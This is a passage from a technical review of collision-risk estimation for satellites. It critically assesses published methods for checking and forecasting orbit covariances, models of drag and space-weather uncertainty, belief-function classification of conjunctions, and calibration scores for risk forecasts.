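The trace compares the real spread with the reported spread, and $b$ is the average error. An average of 12 could come from errors twice as large as reported, or from a correct covariance around a path that is consistently wrong by three standard deviations. Enlarging the covariance is appropriate in the first case, but the second requires a better orbit model. The average can also be exactly 3 when the covariance is wrong, for example if the real variance is 2.8 times the reported one along the track and a tenth of it in the other two directions. Analysts should compare the whole distribution with the expected one and check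 each direction separately.

Canal, Cano and colleagues (2024), in *Covariance estimation and fusion for ephemeris-only catalogues*, applied the test to the US military's high-precision catalogue, which gives positions without covariances. Their reference orbits, for Europe's Sentinel satellites, are accurate to within a centimetre, so they could ignore $\Sigma_{\text{later}}$. The existing method estimated each object's covariance from the differences between its successive catalogue orbits. But orbits published up to three or four days apart often rely on many of the same observations, so they share errors. These errors cancel when the orbits are compared, which makes the estimated covariance too small.

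Canal and colleagues combined covariances from several days. Covariance union, which produces an ellipsoid large enough to enclose those it combines, gave consistently more realistic results than the existing method. Covariance intersection, which produces a tighter ellipsoid, was inadequate on its own.

Analysts can also use the test to correct a covariance. Zaidi and Hejduk (2016), in *Earth Observing System Covariance Realism*, added random disturbances to the modelled forces on NASA satellites until the distances fitted the chi-square distribution. The corrected covariances passed for up to 80 to 90% of the prediction period, but only after Zaidi and Hejduk removed outliers linked to persistently high or extreme solar activity. The result is good for ordinary conditions but provides little evidence that the correction works during such activity, when predictions are worst.

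Someone with only an archive of CDMs can still run a partial test. If an early message has covariance $D_0$ in the conjunction plane and a later one has $D_1$, the change in the estimated miss vector between them should have covariance $D_0-D_1$. The squared length of that change, scaled by this covariance, should follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The test can show that early covariances are too small, but it can't detect errors that persist into the last message.

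### Forecasting the covariance in a later message

*Implementation and Comparison of Data-Based Methods for Collision Avoidance in Satellite Operations* (Metz, Letizia and Simon, 2021) used a non-anonymised version of ESA's archive, with 221,767 CDMs from 18,702 events. It used messages received at least two days before TCA to predict the standard deviations of the debris position in the last CDM. Every event provides a useful example for this target, whereas only about 3% of events ended with a Pc above $10^{-6}$.

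They compared a random forest that received all the available features with an LSTM that received only the history of the quantity it had to predict. For the along-track standard deviation, which is usually the largest, the results were almost the same:

| Model | Root-mean-square error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6,567 m | 0.804 |
| LSTM | 6,560 m | 0.787 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation between events that the predictions explain. On the same test events, the model with the smaller error would also have the higher $R^2$, so the recurrent network and the forest were probably tested on different events. The table therefore doesn't support Metz and colleagues' conclusion that recurrent networks already outperform the forest.

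Both models made their worst errors on events in which sensors observed the fragment once at the start and then not again for days, while new messages updated only the satellite's data. The fragment's covariance stayed nearly constant until a new observation in the last two days suddenly shrank it. Nothing in the earlier messages indicated that this observation was coming. Metz and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of observations before making a forecast, which is sensible but leaves out poorly tracked fragments.

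They then computed Pc from the forest's predictions. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, they flagged 72 of the 95 high-risk events and 35 of the 2,456 others, giving an $F_2$ of 0.739. Persistence had the same $F_2$ in ESA's competition, but on different events. They report no persistence score for their own test set. Their calculation also used the satellite's state and covariance from the last CDM, which an operator would not yet have.

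To get a range for Pc, Metz and colleagues sampled standard deviations from the training examples that the forest classed as similar. For most high-risk events, the lower end of the 5–95% range reached the floor of $10^{-30}$, which makes the range nearly useless. This is probably because they shrank the covariance but kept the estimated miss fixed. For the invented fragment five days before TCA, with an estimated miss of 500 m and 100 m, reducing the standard deviations to 50 m and 20 m without moving the estimate would give a Pc of about $4\times10^{-29}$. In reality, the tracking that shrinks the covariance also moves the estimate, possibly towards zero. A credible range for Pc therefore requires a forecast of the covariance and a matching forecast of the miss vector.

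*Predicting the Position Uncertainty at the Time of Closest Approach* (Guimarães, Soares and Manfletti, 2023) uses a *diffusion model*, a type of network better known for generating images, to forecast how the debris's along-track uncertainty develops over the last two days. During training, software adds random noise to real histories in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse each step. It can then generate realistic new histories from pure noise.

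To forecast a particular event, the model has to produce an ending that fits the known beginning. Guimarães and colleagues borrowed a technique for filling in missing parts of pictures. At every step of noise removal, the software combines two versions of the history:

$$x_{s-1}=m\odot x^{\text{known}}_{s-1}+(1-m)\odot x^{\text{generated}}_{s-1}$$

Here $s$ counts the noise steps, and $m$ is 1 at times with data and 0 at future times. The known part is the real history with the appropriate amount of noise added. The network generates the rest, and each repetition gives a different continuation.

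The test covered 1,000 conjunctions:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2,772 m | 5,604 m |
| Transformer | 1,787 m | 3,525 m |
| Diffusion model | 930 m | 2,989 m |

This is a much larger gain over persistence than models have achieved for Pc, which makes sense because covariances tend to shrink in a regular way as TCA approaches. The diffusion model's root-mean-square error is 3.2 times its mean absolute error, compared with 1.25 for Gaussian errors, so most of its forecasts are close and a few are very wrong. One of the worst was for an event with a large covariance before the cut-off, and Guimarães and colleagues see poor forecasts for such events as a pattern.

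The size of the gain may partly depend on how the researchers prepared the data. They filled an hourly grid by interpolating between messages. If they did this before hiding the last two days, the values just before the cut-off would contain some information from the first hidden message. The paper doesn't say which step came first.

They also plotted ranges based on 32 generated endings per event. Some contained the true values, and one became far too wide although the central forecast was good. They did not measure coverage across the 1,000 events, so the ranges remain untested. They also compared the forecasts with covariances reported later, which a forecast can match perfectly and still fail the chi-square test.

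### Covariances for catalogues that have none

To check a planned manoeuvre against all tracked objects, an operator needs thousands of covariances. The public catalogues contain only orbits, so analysts estimate *synthetic* covariances from other data. ESA's DRAMA software sorts past CDMs into classes by object size and orbit, and fits a simple formula to the uncertainties in each class. The German Space Operations Center extended this approach by including solar activity. When a class contains few or no CDMs, analysts have to use values from a neighbouring class. If that class covers orbits with a higher inclination, the covariance can be too small, because sensors observe low-inclination objects less well.

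In *Approximating Orbit Uncertainties of Catalog Objects using Neural Networks* (2025), Popplewell and Kwon replaced the classes with neural networks. They used about 550,000 NASA CDMs involving nine satellites and 4,928 other objects. The networks predict three position variances and three correlations from 24 inputs, including the object's orbit, its radar cross-section, solar activity and the time to TCA. They trained one general network on all the data and five specialist networks, each on a group of similar objects. The groups differed mainly in radar cross-section.

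Popplewell and Kwon computed Pc with each predicted covariance and checked whether this would change the operator's decision at a threshold of 1 in 10,000. With the general network, 99.57% of decisions stayed the same, 0.19% changed to an unnecessary manoeuvre and 0.24% changed to a missed one. They consider this sufficient for non-critical work, but the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of cases required a manoeuvre. In the NASA archive that Elkantassi and colleagues studied, about 0.4 to 0.7% of events exceeded the threshold, depending on the hard-body radius. If the share was similar here, the network missed between a third and three-fifths of the required manoeuvres.

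The specialist network for the smallest objects, which make up over 90% of the grouped data, had 0.32% missed manoeuvres and 0.00% unnecessary ones. A network that never recommended a manoeuvre would produce the same pattern.

Popplewell and Kwon also used a version of Monte Carlo dropout to compute a confidence interval for Pc. The general network's intervals contained the Pc from the CDM in 86.3% of cases, and the specialists' intervals did in 92.2 to 100%. They call the general network's result poor and say the ideal is nearly 100%. However, an interval's coverage should match its stated confidence level, which the paper does not give, and an interval wide enough to cover every case may be too wide to be useful.

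The test cases came from a random split of the same archive, and the nine satellites have nearly identical orbits, as Popplewell and Kwon acknowledge. The results therefore provide little evidence about satellites in other orbits.

In *Scalable LEO Conjunction Screening using Adaptive Synthetic-Covariance Thresholds*, Srinivas, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate position uncertainty without training a model. For each object, they take up to eight past orbits from the public catalogue, predict its positions from each, and compare these with positions predicted from the newest orbit. They use the sample covariance of the differences as the object's covariance and propagate it for seven days with models of gravity and drag. The estimate adapts to each object's history, but the method learns no parameters from other objects.

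Srinivas and colleagues use the covariance in an early screening stage that discards pairs of objects whose altitude ranges don't overlap. Existing filters often extend every range by a fixed 50 km, but theirs extends each object's range by two standard deviations of its altitude error. It still uses 50 km for objects whose history is too short, which were 8,507 of the 33,791. This left 162.8 million possible pairs, 29% fewer than the fixed margin left.

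The filter kept every known close approach in two reference sets, of 98 and 1,768 pairs. The smaller set barely tests the filter because it came from the same propagation method as the altitude ranges and included only pairs that passed within 5 km of each other. Each range already had 5 km of padding, so the filter would have kept practically all of these pairs even with no uncertainty margin. The larger set is a better test because it came from a different propagation method.

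Srinivas and colleagues also compared their covariances with NASA's in 97 cases:

| Direction | Median ratio of variances (synthetic to NASA) | Share within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Radial | 5.95 | 48.5% |
| Along the track | 0.18 | 49.5% |
| Across the track | 21.77 | 38.1% |

Srinivas and colleagues obtained a typical standard deviation about 2.4 times NASA's in the radial direction and less than half of NASA's along the track. A radial value that is too large makes the altitude filter more cautious, so the method suits its purpose. Using these covariances to compute Pc would be a mistake, and the researchers do not claim that they are calibrated.

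### Why drag dominates the error

The along-track direction is hard to predict mainly because of atmospheric drag, which slows an object at a rate of

$$a_D=\frac{1}{2}\rho v^2B,\qquad B=\frac{C_dA}{m}$$

where $\rho$ is the air density and $v$ the speed relative to the air. The ballistic coefficient $B$ combines the object's drag coefficient $C_d$, frontal area $A$ and mass $m$. Over one month, according to a study by Hejduk and Snow that Parker, Freeman and colleagues, in *Influences of Space Weather Forecasting Uncertainty on Satellite Conjunction Assessment* (2024), cite, uncertainty in density outweighed uncertainty in $B$ 92% of the time.

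Drag lowers the orbit, and an object in a lower orbit goes round the Earth faster. A density error therefore changes the orbital period, and the position error grows with every revolution. If the forecast density is wrong by a constant fraction $\varepsilon$, the along-track error after a time $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2}\,\varepsilon\,a_D\,t^2$$

For an object at 550 km with $B=0.02$ m²/kg, in air with a density of $2\times10^{-13}$ kg/m³, a 10% density error shifts its predicted position by about 130 m after one day, 1.2 km after three days and 6.3 km after seven.

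The growth depends on how long each density error lasts. If the 10% error changed independently every three hours, the typical displacement after seven days would be only about 1 km. A learned density model could therefore give the right density uncertainty at every moment and still lead to a position uncertainty that is wrong by a factor of six. To be useful for collision assessment, its forecasts need to include how errors persist. They should also account for density errors that both objects share. Parker and colleagues note that Gondelach, Linares and Siew did this by including a correlation between the two objects' position errors.

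Software often represents density uncertainty more crudely, as extra, usually Gaussian, uncertainty in the ballistic coefficient. This makes it impossible to tell whether a large covariance comes from a tumbling object or from unsettled space weather. The US military's density model is very accurate because it uses the observed drag on reference objects, but most operators can't obtain its predictions. They plan manoeuvres with other models, whose densities may differ from those used to produce the CDM.

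### How space-weather forecasts change the decision

Density models need forecasts of solar and geomagnetic activity. *F10.7*, the Sun's radio emission at a wavelength of 10.7 cm, is used as a proxy for the ultraviolet radiation that heats the upper atmosphere. *Kp* measures disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field on a scale from 0 to 9. Most official forecasts give a single value for each, without an uncertainty estimate. Kp forecasts are reliable only about 6 to 20 hours ahead.

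Parker and colleagues learned the missing uncertainty from historical records. Their forecast starts from persistence and adds the distribution of past persistence errors, given the current value and the forecast's lead time. They used Gaussian distributions for F10.7 and a beta distribution for Kp. The beta distribution stays within the limits of the Kp scale and can be skewed, which is useful when Kp is near zero and can only rise. They fed samples from these forecasts into a standard density model, so the learned part is the forecast of the model's inputs and their uncertainty.

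They then simulated an encounter that ends in a collision and calculated how often Pc would exceed 1 in 10,000 at different times before TCA. The simulation covered a week near solar maximum in 2003 that included a severe storm. They assumed perfect tracking every three hours, so all the uncertainty came from space weather forecasts.

| Altitude | Both forecasts uncertain | F10.7 known exactly |
|---|---|---|
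| 650 km | Reliable warning only about 3 hours before TCA | Very little extra notice |
| 850 km | Good decision possible about 12 hours before TCA | Nearly 24 hours of extra notice |

More than four days before TCA, Pc never reached the threshold at either altitude, although the objects were certain to collide. This is because, for a combined radius of 60 m (30 m per object), the formula for the probability of detection gives zero once the product of the standard deviations in the conjunction plane exceeds 18 km². With a combined radius of 10 m, the limit would be 36 times lower, and most warnings would come even later.

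Forecasts of Kp were much poorer than those of F10.7, but errors in the F10.7 forecasts caused most of the position error because density is so sensitive to ultraviolet radiation. An operator at 850 km would gain more from better forecasts of F10.7 than of Kp. At 650 km, improving either forecast alone would hardly help. These altitudes apply when the Sun is active, and the region where better forecasts help is lower when the Sun is quiet.

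The exact hours depend on a single week and on assumptions with opposite effects. Assuming perfect tracking makes the warnings earlier than they would be in practice, while forecasting F10.7 by simple persistence is probably less accurate than the best forecasts. The simulation also included only collisions, so it doesn't show how many unnecessary manoeuvres the same forecasts would cause.

Parker and colleagues found a possible real example in ESA's public archive. Geomagnetic activity rose between four and two days before TCA, the predicted miss distance then dropped sharply, and Pc jumped after days of decline, though it stayed below the usual manoeuvre thresholds. One event can't establish the cause, but unforecast density changes could explain some of the late jumps that the best teams in ESA's competition failed to predict. A model that receives only a single-value forecast of solar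 activity can't estimate how likely such a jump is.

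## Allowing for imprecise knowledge in the warning messages

An analyst without a better covariance can still allow for possible errors in the reported one. In *Treatment of epistemic uncertainty in conjunction analysis with Dempster-Shafer theory*, Sánchez, Vasile and colleagues (2024) assume that the miss vector and covariance in every CDM are only roughly right, and work out how much Pc could therefore vary. They list three epistemic causes of this imprecision: errors in the model that propagates the orbits, errors in the last observed state, and the assumption that position errors are Gaussian.

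A single Pc cannot represent this kind of doubt. An analyst who distrusts the tracking can only enlarge the covariance, which may dilute Pc and make the event look safer.

### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976 based on earlier work by Arthur Dempster, lets an analyst assign a share of the evidence, called a *mass*, to a whole interval without specifying how it is spread inside. The masses add up to 1. An ordinary probability distribution requires more detail, because it specifies how likely each value is.

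Two sums then bound the probability of any statement $A$. *Belief* adds the masses of the intervals $B_i$ in which the statement is true throughout. *Plausibility* adds the masses of those in which it is true at least somewhere:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B_i\subseteq A}m(B_i),\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B_i\cap A\neq\varnothing}m(B_i)$$

Every ordinary distribution that agrees with the masses gives $A$ a probability between these two numbers.

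For example, take the invented fragment two days before TCA, with a hard-body radius of 10 m, standard deviations of 200 m and 50 m, and an estimated miss of 50 m along the short axis. Suppose that only the estimate along the long axis is in doubt, and that the analyst assigns masses to three intervals. The small-circle approximation gives the range of Pc in each:

| Estimated miss along the long axis | Mass | Lowest Pc | Highest Pc |
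|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 m | 0.2 | 9.8 in 10,000 | 27 in 10,000 |
| 300 to 600 m | 0.3 | 0.34 in 10,000 | 9.8 in 10,000 |
| 600 to 800 m | 0.5 | 0.01 in 10,000 | 0.34 in 10,000 |

The statement that Pc is at least 1 in 10,000 holds throughout the first interval, in part of the second and nowhere in the third. Its belief is therefore 0.2 and its plausibility is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the latest CDM put the estimate at 700 m, the operator would see only a Pc of about 7 in a million.

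To get one number instead of two, the analyst would have to decide how the middle mass is distributed. Spreading it evenly gives 0.42, but nothing in the evidence supports an even spread. With no evidence, the analyst would put all the mass on one interval from 100 to 800 m, and the bounds would widen to 0 and 1.

### From a series of messages to a class

Sánchez and colleagues derive the masses from the disagreement between successive CDMs. They take five numbers from each message: the two components of the estimated miss vector in the conjunction plane, the variance of each component, and the covariance between the two components. They treat the successive values of each number as samples from an unknown distribution.

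Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ samples that are no larger than $x$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the true cumulative distribution $F$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$F_n(x)-\varepsilon\le F(x)\le F_n(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The researchers set $\delta$ to 0.5. With ten messages, $\varepsilon$ is 0.26, so if half the samples lie below some value, the true probability of falling below it could be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

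The software fits a smooth curve to each edge of the band and cuts the region between the curves into slices of equal height. Two cuts produce three intervals, which may overlap, for each number, and each interval receives a mass of one third. Choosing one interval for each of the five numbers gives $3^5=243$ combinations, each with a mass of 1/243. An optimiser then finds the lowest and highest Pc within each combination, and the belief and plausibility follow as in the small example.

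The software gives later messages more weight, according to a curve fitted to the shrinking covariance. It also discards combinations that contain no actual message and shares their mass among the rest. This partly makes up for the false assumption that the five numbers are independent.

The class depends on the time left, the plausibility that Pc is at least 1 in 10,000, and the gap between belief and plausibility. To measure the gap, the software calculates belief and plausibility for every Pc threshold from $10^{-30}$ to 1, plots them on a logarithmic scale, and divides the area between the two curves by the largest possible area. A gap of 10% or more counts as large.

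| Time to TCA | Plausibility of a high Pc | Gap | Class and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | Below 1/243 | Any | 5: no action |
| Up to 3 days | At least 1/243 | Small | 1: manoeuvre |
| Up to 3 days | At least 1/243 | Large | 0: uncertain, manoeuvre as a worst-case solution |
| 3 to 5 days | Below 1/243 | Any | 4: no action yet |
| 3 to 5 days | At least 1/243 | Small | 2: prepare a manoeuvre |
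| 3 to 5 days | At least 1/243 | Large | 3: get more observations |
| Over 5 days | Any | Any | 3: get more observations |

### Comparison with ESA and CNES decisions

Sánchez and colleagues applied the classes to four real conjunctions. For the two with consistent messages, the method agreed with ESA, recommending a manoeuvre for one and no action for the other.

In the third event, Pc started close to the threshold and then fell well below it. ESA, which treats the last CDM as the best available knowledge, did nothing. The method put the event in Class 0, although the plausibility of a high Pc was below 0.2 and the belief was zero.

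The fourth event came from CNES, the French space agency. About 1.2 days before TCA, a message gave a Pc below 1 in 100,000, but the next three messages indicated a high risk, and CNES moved the satellite. The method again assigned Class 0, with a plausibility close to 1 and a belief above zero. An operator who saw only the class could not have distinguished this event from the third.

CNES allows for doubt more simply, by multiplying each object's covariance by a factor and taking the highest Pc that any permitted pair of factors produces. The permitted factors come from a chi-square comparison of earlier messages with the last one. For the fourth event, this scaled Pc stayed above 1 in 1,000 even when the ordinary Pc dipped. However, the method adjusts only the covariance, not the estimated miss.

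A larger comparison used 36,072 conjunctions of ESA's Swarm-A satellite from 2015 to 2022. ESA had escalated 20 of them for closer study and manoeuvred for two. One day before TCA, when 32,108 of the events had enough messages, the method recommended three manoeuvres and classed 172 events as uncertain. That is about 20 uncertain events a year, which a control team could probably review by hand.

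The similar number of manoeuvres is weak evidence for the method, because it depends on where the boundary for a large gap lies:

| Gap that counts as large | Manoeuvre | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 172 |
| 50% | 68 | 107 |
| 80% | 98 | 77 |

The total is 175 in every row, so changing the boundary only moves events between the two classes. Sánchez and colleagues chose 10% because it separated the first of their four events from the third and fourth. They conclude that the method avoids missed dangers without adding false alarms, but none of the Swarm-A events has a known outcome that could confirm this. An operator who followed the Class 0 advice literally would have manoeuvred 175 times.

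### Problems with the bounds

The plausibility limit of 1/243 is so low that a single combination reaches it. The first test therefore checks only whether any combination allows a Pc of 1 in 10,000, however little evidence supports that combination. This is deliberately cautious, but it does not use the masses, which were the reason for adopting the theory.

The gap has a different fault, which is that it counts differences that don't matter to an operator. In the small example, the gap is about 4%, so the event falls into Class 1 and the advice is to manoeuvre. If the third interval instead ran from 600 to 3,000 m, the added distances would all be safe, and the belief and plausibility at the threshold would still be 0.2 and 0.5. But the lowest Pc in that interval would drop to the floor of $10^{-30}$, the gap would grow to about 44%, and the event would move to Class 0. Measuring the gap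 only near the manoeuvre threshold would avoid this.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band assumes independent samples from one distribution. Successive CDMs share tracking data, and their covariances normally shrink, so the stated 50% confidence is not a real coverage rate. Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the messages in real sequences don't all follow the same distribution. The method can also count ordinary gains in precision as conflict between messages, since a message with a standard deviation of 1,000 m and a later one with 200 m may both be correct. Among the Swarm-A events, the uncertain share rose from 0.5% three days before TCA to 0.8% at the last message, although tracking usually improves over that time. The researchers attribute the rise to growing disagreement between messages, but part of it may come from keeping old messages in the calculation.

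Misleading messages are kept because an operator who has only CDMs can't tell which ones they are. In one Swarm-A event, the uncertainty ellipse turned by almost 90 degrees about four days before TCA while Pc stayed near the threshold. Pc alone did not show this change, but the plausibility of a high Pc remained high to the end. The method is most useful in cases like this.

This approach does not eliminate probability dilution. If a fragment goes unobserved for days, its messages may all contain the same very large covariance. If that covariance is large enough, no combination can reach the threshold, and the event is assigned to Class 5. Balch and colleagues' false confidence theorem still applies because each combination uses the ordinary Pc formula.

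For uncertain events, Sánchez and colleagues recommend that operators look at the belief and plausibility curves as well as the class. If time remains, they advise making new observations, which help only if they are better than the old ones. When none are available, they suggest weighing the cost of a manoeuvre against the consequences of a collision. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the operator. They also plan to account for the links between the five numbers, which should narrow the bounds. They propose using simulated events to tune the boundaries.

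### A learned copy of the classification

The full calculation takes about 78 seconds for an event with 15 messages, and longer with more intervals. Sánchez, Rodríguez-Fernández and Vasile (2024), in *Robust Classification with Belief Functions and Deep Learning Applied to STM*, trained five models to predict the class directly:

- a random forest that receives the intervals
- a random forest that receives the latest CDMs
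- LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to CatBoost, with the same CDMs
- LightGBM with the previous message's class as an extra input
- a Transformer with the whole series of CDMs and the previous class

The first model saves little time, because computing the intervals takes 75 of the 78 seconds. The others need between 0.03 and 0.16 seconds.

They trained the models either on 1,000 simulated encounters, half of them collisions, or on about 36,000 real events from one ESA mission. A second ESA mission, with about as many events, served only for testing. The mix of classes was very different in the simulated and real data:

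| Class | Simulated messages | First real mission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncertain, close to TCA) | 25.3% | 0.46% |
| 1 (manoeuvre) | 46.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 (prepare a manoeuvre) | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| 3 (get more observations) | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| 4 (no action yet) | 5.1% | 30.9% |
| 5 (no action) | 7.0% | 57.9% |

The researchers kept all messages from an event on the same side of the split and scored each class with $F_2$. Models trained and tested on simulated events did well in every class. The Transformer and the LightGBM model with the previous class matched or beat the forest that received the intervals.

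On real events, the models trained on simulations failed on Classes 1 and 2, which matter most. The best of the five, the LightGBM model with the previous class, scored below 0.05 on those classes but about 0.9 or higher on Classes 3 to 5. For training on real data, the first mission supplied only about 100 messages in Classes 1 and 2 combined, and some models never predicted either class. The Transformer trained on one real mission did fairly well on the other, but no model trained on real data recognised Class 2 there.

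The simulations were a poor substitute for real conjunctions because even the safe encounters had true miss distances of at most 200 m, and the orbits did not include drag. The researchers blame class imbalance and call for more balanced data and more realistic simulations.

High scores on the common classes are easy to achieve. Every message more than five days before TCA is in Class 3 by definition, and almost every later one is in Class 4 or 5, depending on whether more than three days remain. A rule using only the time to TCA would probably classify about 99% of the real messages correctly.

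Adding the previous class as an input greatly improved LightGBM, while adding more past messages made no difference, so the model may largely be repeating that class. The study reports no persistence baseline for the classes. In operation, the previous class would have to come from either the slow calculation or the model's own earlier prediction, which could be wrong.

All five models learn to reproduce the method's classes, so their errors add to any errors in the classes. The researchers knew which simulated events were collisions, so they could have checked the classes too, but they reported only how well the models matched them.

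The main follow-up is a doctoral thesis by Sánchez Fernández-Mellado (2025), *Robust Artificial Intelligence for Space Traffic Management*. It makes the classification part of a larger decision system called CASSANDRA, which also designs manoeuvres, and introduces collision measures meant to avoid dilution. The method's lead developer wrote the thesis, so it is not an independent validation, and published tests by other groups are hard to find.

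## Testing and correcting calibration

The basic test of calibration is to compare forecasts with outcomes for events that were not used to build the model. Few of the uncertainty estimates published for conjunction forecasts have been properly tested. Caldas and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual message arrivals is an exception.

The analyst needs three separate groups of events: one to train the model, one to correct its uncertainties, and one to test the corrected model. Each event should contribute only one forecast at any given time before TCA. The outcome is normally the Pc in the last CDM, so these tests cannot detect errors in Pc itself.

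### Probabilities of a high-risk outcome

To draw a *reliability diagram*, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by their stated probability, then plots the share of events in each bin that ended high-risk against the bin's average forecast. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, but not exactly on it. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 events an average forecast of 0.5%, the number that end high-risk will be between 1 and 10 about 98% of the time.

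Bins of equal width suit conjunctions badly because almost every forecast falls in the lowest one. Medhin and Servadio (2026), in *Beyond the Cube*, had an extreme version of this problem. They tested a fast method that long-term debris simulations use to estimate collision probabilities, and their simulation recorded which pairs of objects actually collided. They spaced the bins logarithmically and fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which amounts to

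$$f=A\,p^{m}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $f$ the observed frequency. Perfect calibration requires both $A$ and $m$ to be 1. For the standard method $m$ was 1.13, so a tenfold rise in the prediction went with a 13.5-fold rise in the frequency. One correction brought $m$ to 0.997, but only a different one, with $m$ at 0.98 and $A$ at 0.975, came within 3% on both.

A logarithmic plot cannot show a forecast of exactly zero, so Medhin and Servadio counted those cases separately. The standard method gave zero probability to 7.09% of the collisions. A better search for nearby pairs cut this to 0.55% but left the slope at 1.10, so a model can give zero probability to far fewer collisions with hardly any improvement in its slope.

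Diagrams are awkward for comparing several models. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, describe three measures that each give a single number, with lower values better. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of events $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|f_b-\bar p_b\right|$$

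The *Brier score* is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event ended high-risk and 0 if it didn't. (Some studies sum over both classes, which doubles the score.) The *log score* is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

The Brier and log scores are *proper*, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. ESA's competition score was not proper, and neither is the ECE, since a model that gives every event the average probability can have an ECE of zero.

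### Why a good average means little

Suppose that 30 of 10,000 events end with a Pc above the operator's threshold. Four models might score as follows:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every event | 0.003 | 0.0030 | infinite |
| 0.3% for every event | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0204 |
| 20% for 100 events (20 of them high-risk), 0.1% for the rest | 0 | 0.0026 | 0.0129 |
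| 90% for the same 100 events, 0.1% for the rest | 0.007 | 0.0075 | 0.0265 |

The first two models are useless for triage, yet their Brier scores are far better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The fourth is badly overconfident, but its ECE is only 0.7%, because the 100 events on which it is wrong by 70 percentage points make up 1% of the total. The log score separates the models better, but a single high-risk event with a forecast of zero makes it infinite.

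A score therefore has to be compared with that of a reference forecast. The third model improves the Brier score by 13% and the log score by 37% relative to the constant forecast of 0.3%. Persistence, converted to probabilities, is a more useful reference and harder to beat.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good triage either. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, compared two ways of estimating the probability that a classifier had made a mistake. Their Brier scores were almost equal (0.0533 and 0.0535). The second had a lower ECE (0.0192 against 0.0261) but was clearly worse at ranking the mistakes. The difference in ECE is weak evidence, according to the study, because there were few mistakes, spread over 15 bins. High-risk conjunctions are also rare, so they will usually cause the same difficulty.

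Averages also let opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model gives a 2% probability of ending high-risk to each of 1,000 events in low orbit and 1,000 in geostationary orbit, and 35 of the low-orbit events and 5 of the geostationary ones end high-risk. Overall, 2% of the events end high-risk, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it underestimates the risk in low orbit and overestimates it in geostationary orbit. An analyst should therefore report results separately by latest Pc, time to TCA and orbit. A model can be calibrated one day before TCA but overconfident five days before, when more can still change.

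Analysts have to group events for reliability diagrams and scores using information that was available when the model made its forecast. If they instead select the events that ended high-risk, the observed frequency of high-risk outcomes is 100% by definition, and any forecast below 100% will look too low even if the model is well calibrated.

Splitting the data into groups quickly reduces the number of events in each. If a calibrated model expects 20 high-risk events in a group, chance alone can easily shift the count by nine in either direction, so a test on that group can't reliably detect a relative error in the probabilities smaller than about 45%.

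### Ranges and full distributions

For a continuous forecast, such as the final $\log_{10}P_c$ or miss distance, the first test is to measure coverage. If the true coverage is $c$, the value measured on $n$ independent events has a standard error of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. For 95% intervals, that is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 events and 4 points with 30.

High coverage alone is easy to achieve. In ESA's public archive, an interval from zero to just under $10^{-6}$, issued for every event regardless of its messages, would have contained the final Pc 96.6% of the time but missed every high-risk event.

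Analysts should thus report the width of the intervals alongside their coverage, again by group. The *interval score* combines the two. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with intended miss rate $\alpha$, it is the width $u-l$ plus $2/\alpha$ times any distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. For a 95% interval, an outcome one power of ten above the upper end adds as much to the score as 40 powers of ten of extra width. The continuous ranked probability score, which Shahid and colleagues used in training, is the corresponding score for a complete distribution.

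Haußmann and colleagues warn that correct coverage can also hide a bias. If Gaussian forecasts are consistently one standard deviation too low, 95% intervals will still contain 95% of outcomes if they are about 35% too wide. Almost all the outcomes outside the intervals will then be risks higher than forecast. To find such a bias, an analyst can divide each error by its stated standard deviation. For correct Gaussian forecasts, the results should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

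The *probability integral transform* (PIT) checks every interval at once. If the model forecasts a cumulative distribution $F$ and the outcome is $y$, the PIT value is $u=F(y)$, the probability that the model gave to outcomes no larger than the actual one. Over many events, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram with peaks at both ends means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a slope means that they are biased. If Gaussian forecasts state half the real standard deviation, for example, about 41% of PIT values fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, when only 10% should. (The chi-square test of covariances applies a similar idea to position errors in several directions at once.)

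Forecasts of Pc need a small adjustment because about 62% of the events in ESA's archive ended at or below the common floor of $10^{-30}$. These events all have the same outcome, so $F$ jumps at that point and the histogram can't be even, however good the model is. The usual remedy is to draw $u$ at random between the value of $F$ just below the jump and its value at the jump. For a model that produces samples, such as Pinto and colleagues' dropout network, the analyst can instead use the rank of the outcome among the samples.

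### Recalibration

If the tests show a systematic error, the analyst can often correct it without retraining the model. *Recalibration* uses held-out events, in their natural proportions, to learn a function that converts the model's output into a better-calibrated one.

Logistic scaling changes the odds with two parameters:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

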